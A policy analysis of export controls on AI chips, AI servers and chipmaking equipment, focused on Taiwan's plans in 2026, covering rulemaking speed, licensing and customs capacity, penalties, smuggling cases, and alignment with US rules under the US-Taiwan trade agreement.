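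Japan seems to have copied the older test as well. Its 2025 additions included AI chips with a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Asia Business Daily. Using the older test has probably done little harm so far, because neither country sells many processors of this type to China. Taiwan assembles AI servers in large numbers, so a copy nearly three years out of date would matter far more there.

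### What the delay in 2023 may have cost

The best-known evidence on the effects of delay comes from a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which Allen and Goldston cite. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5 billion in the same months of 2023, an increase of 72 per cent. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Allen and Goldston conclude that the delay before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect allowed Chinese companies to stockpile on a massive scale.

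The timing and the countries of origin fit that explanation well. Chinese factories had known since March that some machines would soon need a licence, so they had a strong reason to take delivery early. Comparing the same months in both years also removes most seasonal effects.

But the figures cover all chipmaking machines, including many that the new controls did not restrict. Chinese companies were also building factories for older types of chip and would have bought a lot of equipment anyway. Suppliers were recovering from shortages that had delayed deliveries in 2022. ASML said later in 2023 that most of its shipments to China at the time filled orders from 2022 or earlier. Some of those buyers may have ordered early because they feared future controls, but they can't have been reacting to an announcement in March 2023.

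The extra $2.1 billion therefore does not measure the harm done by the delay. It probably overstates the stockpiling in those two months, because some of the increase had other causes. It also leaves out any stockpiling before June and after July. The Dutch controls did not begin until September, and ASML had licences to deliver some of the newly controlled machines until the end of the year.

A better estimate would track monthly deliveries of each model. If stockpiling was the main cause, imports of the controlled machines should have risen before the start date and dropped sharply afterwards, while imports of similar uncontrolled machines stayed fairly steady. Dutch and Japanese customs and licensing officials should have much of the data, but no published study has made this comparison.

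Even without a precise figure, delay in controlling machines is likely to do more harm than delay in controlling chips. An AI chip that a Chinese company stockpiled in 2023 was well behind the best ones by 2026, but a lithography machine can keep making chips for a decade or more, as long as its owner can get parts and repairs.

### The case against speed

Companies reasonably complain about rules that arrive without warning. GAO analysed 145 public comments on the three American chip rules and interviewed an outside lawyer and representatives of four companies and two industry associations. Some companies had stopped exporting until they could work out what the rules meant. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. A company with a factory in China struggled to make its suppliers understand what they could still send it, which disrupted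 its supply chain.

Some of this confusion came from the drafting. BIS later had to clarify that it had not meant the 2022 rule to cover telecommunications equipment such as internet routers. Consultation after a rule is issued can also be slow. In October 2024, BIS was still reviewing some of the comments on its October 2023 rules. Several of the people GAO interviewed wanted BIS to return to publishing proposals before issuing rules.

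Companies with complaints are likely to be the ones that write to a regulator, and GAO did not assess whether the controls worked. Slower procedures also produce mistakes. South Korea's July 2026 proposal corrected errors in the annexes and forms of a notice that the ministry had already revised dozens of times. Still, it is hard to see how American security benefited from stopping legitimate exports while lawyers debated how the rules applied to routers.

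When a large country changes its export rules quickly, it also affects companies elsewhere. In November 2026 BIS sharply narrowed a fast track that let approved packaging companies clear chips for designers in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026) reports concern that this will hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and South Korean packaging companies, which had used the fast track for such orders. The South Korean companies learned of the change about two days before it took effect.

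Companies lose more when the government then changes its mind. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework, its worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework also controlled, for the first time, the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Data centres in many countries could receive large quantities of chips only if they met conditions on security, record-keeping and, as Kim describes, some kinds of model training. Most requirements were due to apply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

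For four months, companies had to prepare for a system that never applied to them. Those that took the deadline seriously lost the most, and they may do less to prepare for the next one. Partner governments had objected as well. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands were in the favoured group, but many EU members were not. Two European commissioners said it was in America's interest for the EU to buy advanced chips "without limitations".

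The uncertainty continued after the reversal. In March 2026 the Commerce Department drafted rules that would again have required licences for almost all AI chip exports worldwide, according to Kim. For shipments of more than 200,000 chips, the recipient country would have had to agree to build AI data centres in the United States. A foreign buyer planning a data centre in early 2025 would have faced a worldwide licensing system, its cancellation and a draft of another within about 14 months.

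Haste explains only part of this. BIS left four months between publication and the main deadline, and a longer consultation before publication would not have changed the result of the presidential election. The framework was weak because the government that had to enforce it had not chosen it. A smaller country has good reason to wait until its partner's policy looks settled before copying rules this broad.

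### Scheduled reviews and an emergency route

A small ministry can avoid some of these problems by using two procedures. Under the normal procedure, it could revise its technology list on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, allowing 60 days for comments and giving the start date in the first notice. Under an emergency procedure, a control could take effect on the day it is published. The ministry would use this procedure only when advance notice would let buyers defeat the control, and each emergency control would expire after, say, six months unless the ministry had put it through the normal procedure.

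Parts of this procedure already exist in the EU and Taiwan. The EU normally gives the European Parliament and the Council two months to object to changes in its dual-use lists. When the Commission urgently needs to remove a destination from a general export authorisation, the change can take effect at once and stays in force unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Taiwan's general administrative law lets officials skip publishing a draft regulation in advance when the matter is urgent and notice is clearly impossible, so the ministry may not need a new statute. The fixed timetable and automatic expiry date would be new.

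The Dutch controls of 2023 would have been a good case for the emergency route. The goods were expensive, there were few exporters, and buyers had a strong reason to hurry. Officials could have explained the rule to ASML in an afternoon. A sudden halt to promised deliveries would have hurt the company, but the ministry could have licensed particular orders while it consulted. The Netherlands would also have needed to act with Japan, since an immediate Dutch control alone would have left Chinese buyers free to rush orders for Japanese machines until July.

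Taiwan's addition of quantum computers to its control list belongs on the ordinary timetable. Nobody has reported a rush to buy them during the comment period, and companies had time to check whether they made anything on the list. Scheduled revisions are also a good time to loosen controls that have proved too broad. South Korea's December 2024 proposal included an exemption for humanitarian medical devices going to Russia, which Asia Business Daily describes as a response to problems that came up while the licensing system was running.

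Taiwan's plan for AI servers is the hardest test. Buyers have known about it since June 2026, so the ministry has lost the advantage of surprise. An emergency rule could have stopped sales that summer, but only if ministers had agreed on a threshold and on which Chinese customers to cover. They could have started with a narrow category, such as servers containing chips above a TPP of 4,800, and used the six months to settle the rest. Taiwanese companies already needed American licences to send such servers to China, so the extra burden on honest exporters would have been small.

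The expiry date is the part most likely to fail. If the ministry falls behind, the control lapses and buyers can place the orders they have been holding back. BIS has far more staff than most allied agencies, yet it could not finish reviewing a set of comments in a year. A sensible compromise would be to let ministers renew an emergency control once, with published reasons. The American experience after 2001 suggests that without a limit they would renew it indefinitely. The ministry could also keep each emergency control to a handful of items, so that it has fewer comments to read.

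A ministry can write down how emergency controls will work years before it needs one, including what happens to goods already in transit, whom exporters can call with questions and when a control ends. Exporters would still not know what the next control would cover, but companies usually cope better with a surprise when they know the procedure.

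## Licensing staff, customs checks and penalties

Once Taiwan puts AI servers on its technology list, it will need trade officials to read the export applications, customs officers to check the crates, and prosecutors to build cases against anyone who ships without a permit. The ministry will need longer to find and train these people than to publish the rule, which it can do in a day.

### From data sheet to courtroom

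Suppose Taiwan has added AI servers to its export control list, and a small company in Taoyuan wants to send 20 of them to a data centre in Malaysia. The company first has to classify the servers, which means finding the entry on the list that describes them. An engineer can do this in minutes for a well-known Nvidia chip, but a custom design takes longer.

The company then applies to the International Trade Administration, which runs the SHTC system. Ministry of Economic Affairs regulations require it to submit its sales documents and either a certificate from the Malaysian government or the buyer's written assurance about the end use. An official checks the classification and considers whether the order makes sense. For example, twenty servers with B300 chips draw close to 300 kilowatts, so a buyer with an ordinary office electricity supply can't be planning to run them. A reviewer with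 engineering experience would notice this, but a clerk might approve the file because the forms were complete.

The regulations set up a task force from several ministries, which officials can consult to assess suspicious exports and verify their destination and purpose. The economics ministry knows the products, but customs has records of earlier shipments and the intelligence agencies may know who owns the buyer. Each extra ministry adds delay, so the task force should review only a small share of applications.

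The permit is normally valid for six months and can cover several shipments. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) bars the company from changing the declared use or end user without permission. Officials could add a condition, such as reporting the serial number of every server. At the port, a customs officer compares the permit with the export declaration, which works well if the company has declared the servers honestly. If the company calls them "computer parts", the officer can catch it only by noticing an odd weight or value, or by opening a crate and recognising the servers.

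The company must keep its records for five years and show them to officials on demand, including evidence of where the goods ended up. Officials can't inspect the data centre without Malaysia's cooperation. If the servers have disappeared, prosecutors will need evidence from at least two countries to show who knew about it.

| Step | Skills | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Engineering, reading control lists | Data sheets, chip models, list codes |
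| Application | Knowledge of the permit rules | Contract, end-use assurance, any foreign approval |
| Technical review | Engineering independent of the seller's | Planned system, power supply, earlier applications |
| Consultation between ministries | Intelligence analysis, knowledge of the buyer's country | Ownership records, intelligence reports, other governments' refusals |
| Licence conditions | Legal drafting | Serial numbers, delivery address |
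| Customs check | Recognising misdeclared goods | Permit and declaration in one system, weights, values |
| Audit | Accounting, site inspection | Delivery, payment and resale records |
| Investigation and prosecution | Tracing money, criminal law | Bank records, messages, shipping papers |

Under Taiwan's regulations, an exporter sending goods outside the designated "restricted areas" can leave out the end-use assurance if the goods are worth less than NT$150,000 (about US$4,600), or if the importer and end user is a government agency, university or academic institution. China is outside the restricted areas for most goods, so a Chinese university could apparently qualify unless it is on the entity list. This exemption may be reasonable for a laboratory instrument, but Taiwan would be wise to exclude AI servers from it.

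### Four licensing systems

Taiwan's International Trade Administration maintains the lists and issues permits, though science park offices also issue permits to companies in the parks. Global Sanctions lists the same agency as responsible for enforcement. Customs is part of the finance ministry. The Foreign Trade Act lets customs officers detain listed goods that pass through Taiwan to a restricted area without permission, but its detention provisions do not mention ordinary exports.

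South Korea's trade ministry decides on licences for dual-use goods, while a separate public body, the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry (KOSTI), has its own specialists who classify products for exporters who ask. The customs service does much of the policing and has expanded quickly. As Yoon & Yang describe, it set up a trade security task force in February 2025 and put dedicated investigators in its Incheon, Busan and Seoul offices that December. In February 2026 it added a permanent investigation division. The reorganisation also makes it easier for the service to work with American customs and homeland security investigators.

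Japan's trade ministry, METI, makes the licensing decisions, but exporters get much of their practical help from the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC). Industry helped to set up this non-profit body in 1989, after Toshiba Machine illegally sold machines for milling submarine propellers to the Soviet Union. CISTEC publishes guides to classification and trains company staff. It cannot grant licences, so exporters can ask it awkward questions without raising them with their regulator.

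In the Netherlands, export licence applications go to the Central Import and Export Office in Groningen, which is part of Dutch customs. Customs therefore handles both licensing and border checks, which should make it easier to match permits to shipments. The foreign ministry sets the policy and decides sensitive cases. One unusual difficulty is that the office's most important applications come from ASML, whose engineers know far more about lithography than its officials do.

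Few official figures exist for comparing these offices. Taiwan's permit counts do not show how many people review the applications or how long each review takes. Congress appropriated $191 million for BIS in fiscal year 2024, less than the $222.4 million the president had requested, but BIS controls a much larger range of exports.

South Korean customs reported detecting trade security violations worth 770.3 billion won between January and May 2026, more than in all of 2025. Illegal exports of strategic items made up 243 billion won of this, roughly US$160 million. The increase is probably due in part to the new investigators, but South Korea has also greatly lengthened its list of goods that need a licence for Russia, so more exports can now count as violations. The figures therefore don't show whether smuggling rose or fell.

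### An illustrative screen of 100,000 shipments

Customs can't open every crate, so it uses software and simple rules to select suspicious shipments. Suppose exporters send 100,000 shipments in a year, 100 of which are diversions, and this screening flags 90 per cent of the diversions and 2 per cent of the other shipments. It would produce 90 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4.3 per cent of alerts would be correct.

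An officer would have to investigate about 23 alerts to find one diversion. The work would occupy about five full-time officers if each alert took four hours, and about 20 if each took two days because someone had to telephone the buyer and look up its owners. With too few staff, the officers would either hold up honest exporters or clear alerts without much thought, which would undo much of the benefit of the screen's 90 per cent success rate.

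| Screen | Alerts | Real diversions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 2,088 | 90 | 4.3% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 2% | 2,097 | 99 | 4.7% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 590 | 90 | 15.3% |
| First screen, then a second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and clears 90% of false ones | 281 | 81 | 28.8% |

Catching more diversions barely changes the workload, but reducing false alerts cuts it by almost three quarters. Better data is probably the cheapest way to reduce them. A screen that checks only company names will flag every buyer with a similar name, and customs could clear many of these buyers immediately if it also had an address or registration number. Taiwan's entity list often lacks these details, so the agency could save customs much work by adding them.

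The second check helps even more, but it misses another nine diversions. It also has to use different information from the first, because if both rely on the buyer's own description of itself, a buyer who lies well will pass both.

Officials would struggle to know how well their screen works. In the first example, the 97,912 shipments that the screen did not flag include ten diversions. If inspectors opened 1,000 of those shipments at random, they would most likely find no diversions and learn almost nothing about the screen. Officials could instead test the screen on records of past smuggling cases, but that would only show whether it catches methods that investigators already know.

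### Why AI chip smuggling was not a crime in Taiwan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article republished by the Taipei Times, that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Officials could only warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, and prosecutors had to rely on other offences, as they later did in Keelung.

This gap dates from 2012. Until then Taiwan classed China as a restricted area, along with Iran, North Korea and a few other countries, and anyone who sent listed goods there without a permit risked five years in prison. Shih (2012) reported in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* that the ministry was about to end this for everything except 12 types of chipmaking equipment. Exporters would still need a permit for other listed goods, but the fine for not having one would be at most NT$300,000, then about US$10,000.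 They could also have their trading rights suspended or revoked.

Officials gave two reasonable arguments for the change: Taiwanese companies had long asked for it, and other major economies also treated China more leniently than Iran. One official denied that Taiwan was loosening its controls, since the list and the permit requirement stayed the same. That was formally true, but an exporter deciding whether to apply for a permit would surely have noticed that the risk of prison was gone.

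Accounts of the gap in 2026 differ on whether exporters already needed a permit to send advanced computing hardware to China. Lai Chung-chiang, convener of the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, a campaign group, told reporters in March that year that the law already classed advanced chips as SHTC. Sending them to China without a permit therefore brought only a fine, he said, unless prosecutors could prove that the seller knowingly meant them for weapons development. But if Taiwan's borrowed European list doesn't cover AI servers, as other reporting suggests, exporters did not need an ordinary permit for them. In that case the ministry has to both list the servers and make China a restricted area for them, because listing alone would leave smugglers facing only the fine.

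The five-year prison terms that the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, described in October 2026 are already in the Foreign Trade Act. Tom's Hardware gives the maximum penalty as five years, a fine of about US$92,500, or both, which matches the Act's penalty for exports to restricted areas. The government is proposing to apply that penalty to AI servers and advanced chips going to China, but had not done so by 7 December 2026. Prosecutors will not be able to use the offence against shipments made before the change.

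The ministry probably does not need the legislature for this. Article 13 of the act lets it announce both the controlled goods and the restricted areas, and in 2012 it announced the looser rules less than a week before they were due to take effect. Newtalk's *綠委偕民團再批經部未處理晶片走私制度漏洞* (2026) reported that Chung Chia-pin of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party still promised an amendment in June. The November hearing considered a proposal from the party's legislators, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *晶片輸陸 經濟部研議加強管制* (2026). A statute could raise the fine and would be harder for a later government to undo, but waiting for one would leave the gap open.

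The new offence will also be limited if Taiwan makes only China a restricted area for AI servers. An exporter who sends servers to Indonesia without a permit will then normally face a fine. Prosecutors seeking a prison sentence will have to show that the exporter knew the servers were going on to China. In the Keelung case, 58 of the 74 servers that reached China went through another country first.

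### The investigations of 2026

The year's largest case began in the United States, where the Justice Department charged three people in March over Super Micro servers. A researcher from Lai's group summarised the indictment at the news conference in Taipei. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to a company in South-East Asia, and then through several intermediaries to China, in transactions worth more than US$2.5 billion since 2024.

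Taiwan already requires anyone re-exporting imported SHTC goods to show officials the country of origin's approval, if that country requires one. This check might have helped if Taiwan had listed these servers, because the exporter would have had to produce an American document. It is less useful for a server assembled in Taiwan around a TSMC chip, since nobody imported the finished product.

On 20 May coast guard investigators in Keelung uncovered suspected smuggling of Super Micro servers. Taiwan made its first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers that month, for falsifying documents. According to Bloomberg, the authorities' announcement left out Japan's role and their suspicion that one batch had already reached Hong Kong.

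*Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group allegedly produced papers stating that 130 servers would stay in Taiwan, and that customs stopped the last 56, which had been declared for Japan. Eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery. Prosecutors accuse the ninth of siphoning money from a distributor, which is probably why *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) counts eight. Super Micro told AP that its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrest of two former employees.

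In a second group of charges on 6 October, prosecutors in New Taipei accused ten people of reselling two American companies' restricted military-grade chips to Hong Kong for delivery to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026).

On 6 December the economics ministry said it was "highly concerned" about companies shipping AI servers to China through third countries. It said it was working with American authorities and that several cases, which it did not identify, were under judicial investigation. Dunya News' *Taiwan working with US to investigate transshipment of AI servers to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the ministry had held 18 sessions that year to remind companies of Taiwanese and foreign rules. The ministry based its plans to widen controls on the trade agreement with the United States and the Foreign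 Trade Act, but its statement did not change any rules.

The ministry was under some pressure to comment. Nvidia had announced on 4 December that it was re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan", Hürriyet Daily News reported. The Financial Times then reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments. Asus and Compal said their operations were normal, but Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1 per cent on the next trading day, according to Stan. Doubts about some companies' shipments can evidently cause large losses for honest exporters and their shareholders.

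### South Korea and Singapore

Unlike Taiwan, South Korea has made it a crime to export strategic items without a licence. Its Foreign Trade Act allows up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the items' value. The maximum rises to seven years or five times the value if the exporter meant to help spread weapons. Officials can also bar an offender from exporting strategic items for up to three years.

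South Korean judges frequently impose suspended sentences or fines even when the unlicensed exports were large, according to *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), a review of recent cases by the law firm Yulchon. The firm's lawyers question whether this deters anyone. Some leniency is reasonable, because Yoon & Yang report that exporters have broken the rules after failing to notice that their product had been added to a control list. But a company that knowingly sends a large shipment to a forbidden buyer may also expect a suspended sentence, and raising the maximum penalty would do little to change that.

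Singapore used a fraud law, as Taiwan did. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and officials suspected they contained Nvidia chips. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so the alleged offence was fraud rather than breaking the American rule. The fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum Taiwan plans for its export offence.

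This long prison sentence depends on prosecutors proving that the men lied to a supplier. As in the Keelung case, the charge would fail if the supplier had known who the real buyer was, so fraud law is a poor substitute for an export offence.

### Longer sentences or more inspectors

Lai's group compares Taiwan unfavourably with the United States, where export offenders face up to 20 years in prison, and Japan, where they face up to ten. Taiwan's proposed five years would not exceed the sentences prosecutors are already seeking in Keelung for forgery and breach of trust. The new offence would still help a great deal, because prosecutors could win a case without proving either of those crimes. They would also have a clear reason to investigate a shipment when nobody had complained.

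The fine is a weaker part of the plan. A server with eight B300 chips sells for several hundred thousand dollars, so the maximum fine would be less than the price of one server. A smuggler with dozens to sell could treat the fine as a business expense. Taiwan would do better to copy South Korea and tie the fine to the value of the goods.

The case for prison sentences longer than five years in Taiwan is less clear. Research on crime, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed in 2013, finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Much of that research concerns ordinary crime, and a manager at a technology company may weigh the risks more carefully than a burglar. But such a manager would also notice if customs almost never physically inspected shipments.

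Detection can also keep goods from leaving the country. Customs stopped 56 servers at Taiwan's border, but even a 20-year sentence would not bring back the 74 that reached China. Once the offence exists in law, the next dollar is therefore probably better spent on inspectors than on longer prison sentences. The legislature's Legal Bureau argued in July for applying controls earlier, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (2026). That seems sensible, since an official who questions a buyer before the factory fills the order has more time than one at the port.

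### Help for small exporters

Additional checks burden small companies most. A large server maker can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of shipments, while a company that exports five times a year may have to pay a lawyer to read the control list. Taiwan waives the permit for some goods worth less than NT$300,000 going to the United States or Japan, but modern AI servers cost more than that.

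A classification service like KOSTI's would help these companies most. Taiwan could make one fairly cheaply for AI servers, because most of them contain one of a few dozen chips. The International Trade Administration could publish a table of common models and answer questions about the rest in writing. An exporter who described the product honestly should not be punished for relying on a wrong answer. The service would need some of the same engineers who review applications, but it would save them from correcting the same mistakes later. Customs would also get more accurate codes.

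Compliance programmes suit larger companies. A Taiwanese exporter with a recognised programme can get one permit that lasts three years and covers many countries, buyers and end users. It must send the agency a review of its own controls by 31 March each year and can lose its status for breaking the rules. This frees a small licensing staff to look at less familiar companies.

The Keelung case is a reason not to rely on such programmes alone, since one of the accused is the Nvidia manager whose job included releasing the chips. A programme can do little about a dishonest person in the most important job unless the company requires a second person to approve the sale and the government sometimes does its own checks.

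Taiwan's present rules would make such a check difficult. A recognised exporter applying for a three-year permit must keep the foreign approval for re-exports available for inspection but does not have to submit it. For shipments to Japan, the regulations appear to let officials waive the permit for recognised exporters if the buyer is not on the entity list. The accused in Keelung allegedly used a new company in Japan, which would not have been on any list. If the ministry adds AI servers to the technology list without changing this rule, a recognised exporter could send them to such a company without any Taiwanese official seeing an application.

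## Coordination with a larger partner

Once Taiwan puts AI servers on its control list, a company that wants to sell one to a customer in Shanghai will need two permits, one from Taipei and one from Washington. Officials in the two capitals will judge the same sale under different laws and may disagree. How much that matters depends on how the two sets of rules relate, which can take three quite different forms, though people tend to call all of them "alignment".

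Compliance means that companies obey the partner's law. TSMC stopped making Huawei's AI chips in 2020 to comply with American rules, and the Taiwanese government had no part in the decision. Alignment means that a country's own rules resemble the partner's, as South Korea's control-list entry for AI chips resembles an American one. Equivalence means that the partner accepts the country's rules in place of its own. Since September 2024, for example, ASML has applied to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences for two of its older machines.

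| | Licence the exporter needs | Who decides on the sale | Who can prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance alone | The partner's | The partner's officials | The partner |
| Alignment | Both | Officials in both countries | Both |
| Equivalence | The home country's | The home country's officials | The home country |

A government can align its export controls with those of the United States on its own, but only the United States can recognize them as equivalent. A country that aligns its controls without getting that recognition ends up with the most paperwork.

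### Exemptions from the FDPR

Equivalent controls are valuable because they can exempt a country's exporters from the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which is often the only reason a Dutch or Japanese exporter would need an American licence. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted those exported from countries with equivalent controls. To qualify, a country must have the machine on its own control list and apply "the same license review policy", according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

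Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, can ship a machine from Japan with only a Japanese licence. If it ships the same machine from a country without similar export controls, it needs an American licence. SEMES, a South Korean toolmaker, needs an American licence even when it ships from South Korea.

BIS also published a list of 33 exempt countries. It includes Japan, Britain, Australia and most EU members, the Netherlands among them, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. American officials told CSIS that the exemption gave Seoul an incentive to join the arrangement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that month that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". American toolmakers had lost sales to the controls, and those losses would have served no purpose if a foreign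 competitor had filled the orders.

Japan's place on the list suggests that the test is partly political. American officials normally refuse licences to export advanced chipmaking machines to China, while Japan announced its controls without a presumption of denial. Japanese officials may be just as strict in practice, but outsiders can't check. South Korea could therefore persuade Washington by copying most of the technical parameters, but even copying all of them might not be enough.

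The 2024 rule may also help the exempt countries keep their companies. ASML had threatened earlier that year to move out of the Netherlands, and CSIS notes that American controls would now apply to it even if it left. But ASML's complaints were more about immigration policy, so this was probably a small consideration.

A separate American benefit covers goods going to the smaller partner. In September 2024 BIS created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls for certain newly controlled items, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. Exporters can send such an item without a licence to a country that BIS recognises as having an equivalent control on it. BIS decides item by item, so a country may qualify for quantum computers but not for etching machines.

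Neither benefit would help Taiwan's server makers much. The FDPR exemption covers chipmaking machines, and the American controls on AI chips have no similar exception for countries with matching rules. Nor do the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. If Taiwan copied the American threshold for AI chips exactly, its companies would still need an American licence to send a server to Shanghai. Taiwan would gain the power to stop and prosecute sales, but its exporters' paperwork would not shrink.

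### The US-Taiwan trade agreement

Taiwan promised in the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (ART) to align its export controls with those of the United States. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), which serve as embassies because the two governments have no diplomatic relations, signed the agreement on 12 February 2026. Article 5.2 covers export controls and places obligations only on Taiwan.

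Under the ART, Taiwan must align with the American export controls in force and make sure that nobody "backfills" by supplying goods that American companies no longer can. It must also adopt further rules to prevent the diversion of advanced chips and related equipment, machine tools, advanced computing items and other critical technologies to "covered nations", which an American defence procurement law defines as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the ART refers to that law instead of naming the countries, Congress could probably add one without asking Taiwan. The duty concerns diversion, so a rule that covered only direct shipments to China would not satisfy it. Most of the servers in the Keelung case went through other countries.

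Another paragraph requires Taiwan to align its rules with America's, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule on semiconductors" (FDPR). This could mean that Taiwan should control at home the goods that the FDPR covers, or that it should write its own FDPR covering servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in other countries. The second reading would be far more demanding, since Taiwan would have to enforce its law in other countries' factories. The ministry's plan to bring local regulations into line with the FDPR, which Chuang reported in November, fits either reading.

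The ART is less strict about named buyers. Taiwan must cooperate and regularly consult "with a view to restricting" its nationals' transactions with anyone on the BIS Entity List or the US Treasury's sanctions lists, but it does not have to copy the names onto its own entity list. The provision could still cover more than Taiwan's list, which applies only to exports from Taiwan, because "transactions" could include purchases and payments, and "nationals" could include Taiwanese people doing business abroad.

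The United States promises little about export controls in return. If it decides that Taiwan is cooperating on security, it "may take such cooperation into account" when administering its own controls. American officials could cite that clause to justify an FDPR exemption, but it does not entitle Taiwan to one.

The larger reward is lower tariffs. According to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, the United States agreed to charge Taiwanese goods 15 per cent or its normal tariff, whichever is higher. The previous rate was 20 per cent, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What’s In the New US-Taiwan “Agreement on Reciprocal Trade”?* (2026). A companion memorandum promises preferential treatment under any separate American tariffs on chips, taking Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment" into account. That may matter more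 than the 15 per cent rate, because chips and electronics make up over 70 per cent of Taiwan's exports to the United States.

Either side can act under its own law if it thinks the other has broken the agreement, and it has to consult the other first only "when practicable". Either side can leave with six months' notice. The United States also keeps the right to impose new tariffs on security grounds, even if Taiwan does everything it promised.

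### Where things stood on 6 December 2026

The agreement was not in force. It takes effect the day after both sides have confirmed that they have completed their internal procedures, and Taiwan's government had not yet sent it to the legislature.

The delay began in Washington in February, the month of the signing, when the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs (ETTV America, *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」*, 2026). In March, the Trump administration opened two trade investigations to replace those tariffs. In one of them, the trade representative determined on 25 November that industrial overcapacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026), but the new tariffs have only been proposed. The proposed rate for Taiwan is the agreed 15 per cent, or 25 per cent if consultations go badly. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings begin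 on 25 January.

Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said on 26 November that the government would submit the ART once this process was over and Taiwan had confirmed its 15 per cent rate, Newtalk reported. Legislators are therefore unlikely to receive it before February. Taiwan is under no urgent tariff pressure, since a 10 per cent rate applies in the meantime. The opposition parties also have a majority in the legislature, and the Kuomintang has criticised the agreement over food safety and harm to local industries such as carmaking.

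| What the ART asks of Taiwan | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Align with American controls in force | Quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment on the list since 11 February, the day before the signing |
| Prevent diversion of advanced chips and servers | Plan to list both; no published threshold or starting date |
| Align with the FDPR | Stated plan; no rule |
| Administrative and criminal enforcement | Prison terms for some exports to restricted areas, but not for AI servers going to China |
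| A catch-all control for national security, and controls on intangible technology | Catch-all still confined to weapons of mass destruction |
| Consult on buyers that the United States has listed | Taiwan already lists most recent American additions by its own choice |

Taiwan is preparing controls to meet commitments that do not yet bind it. The ministry already has the power to list goods under the Foreign Trade Act, so it can list AI servers before the legislature approves the ART. A wider catch-all control may take longer, since the ART provides for Taiwan to "initiate necessary legal reforms" for that.

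### How domestic tools change the relationship

A public entity list lets each government see which buyers the other has missed. DSET found the gaps in Taiwan's list this way, and Taiwanese officials could likewise look for dangerous buyers missing from the American list. Publishing the list also exposes the smaller partner to pressure, because American officials can ask about every missing name. Taiwan can answer more easily if it has recorded why it left a company out.

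When two governments use the same technical parameters, an exporter has to classify a product only once. Matching parameters also make it possible for the partner to waive the second licence, though they do not remove it by themselves. They also help customs. If Taiwan controlled only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, a data-centre chip scoring 3,000 could need an American licence but no Taiwanese one. Taiwanese customs officers would then have no reason to stop the shipment, even if their American colleagues had warned them about it.

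End-use rules matter most for joint investigations. Prosecutors generally need to suspect an offence under their own law before they can search an office or demand bank records. In the Keelung case, they suspected forgery. If an exporter openly sent unlisted power equipment to a Chinese military computing centre, the United States might want evidence from Taiwan, but Taiwanese prosecutors would struggle to open a case. The wider catch-all in the ART would give them grounds to do so.

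Fast procedures shorten the period in which one country acts alone. In 2023, that period gave Chinese buyers months to order Dutch and Japanese machines. But a ministry that can publish a rule in a day will still be weeks late if it first sees the American text on the day BIS releases it. A good emergency procedure also has a diplomatic drawback, because a minister who doesn't want to follow Washington could no longer blame the legal process.

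### The argument for close alignment

The case for aligning Taiwan's controls closely with America's depends on five claims:

1. Taiwan is less safe when China has more advanced computing power.
2. A significant amount of that power reaches China through Taiwan.
3. Taiwanese law can stop this trade in ways that American law cannot.
4. Rules close to America's would work better than rules of Taiwan's own design.
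5. The benefits exceed the costs in sales, Chinese retaliation and freedom of decision.

The claim about safety is easier to accept in Taipei than in The Hague or Seoul, because China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Some people counter that China is less likely to attack an island whose chips it needs. That is a reason to keep selling China ordinary chips, which the current plan would allow, but a weaker reason to sell it AI servers, since Chinese companies already can't legally buy the best ones.

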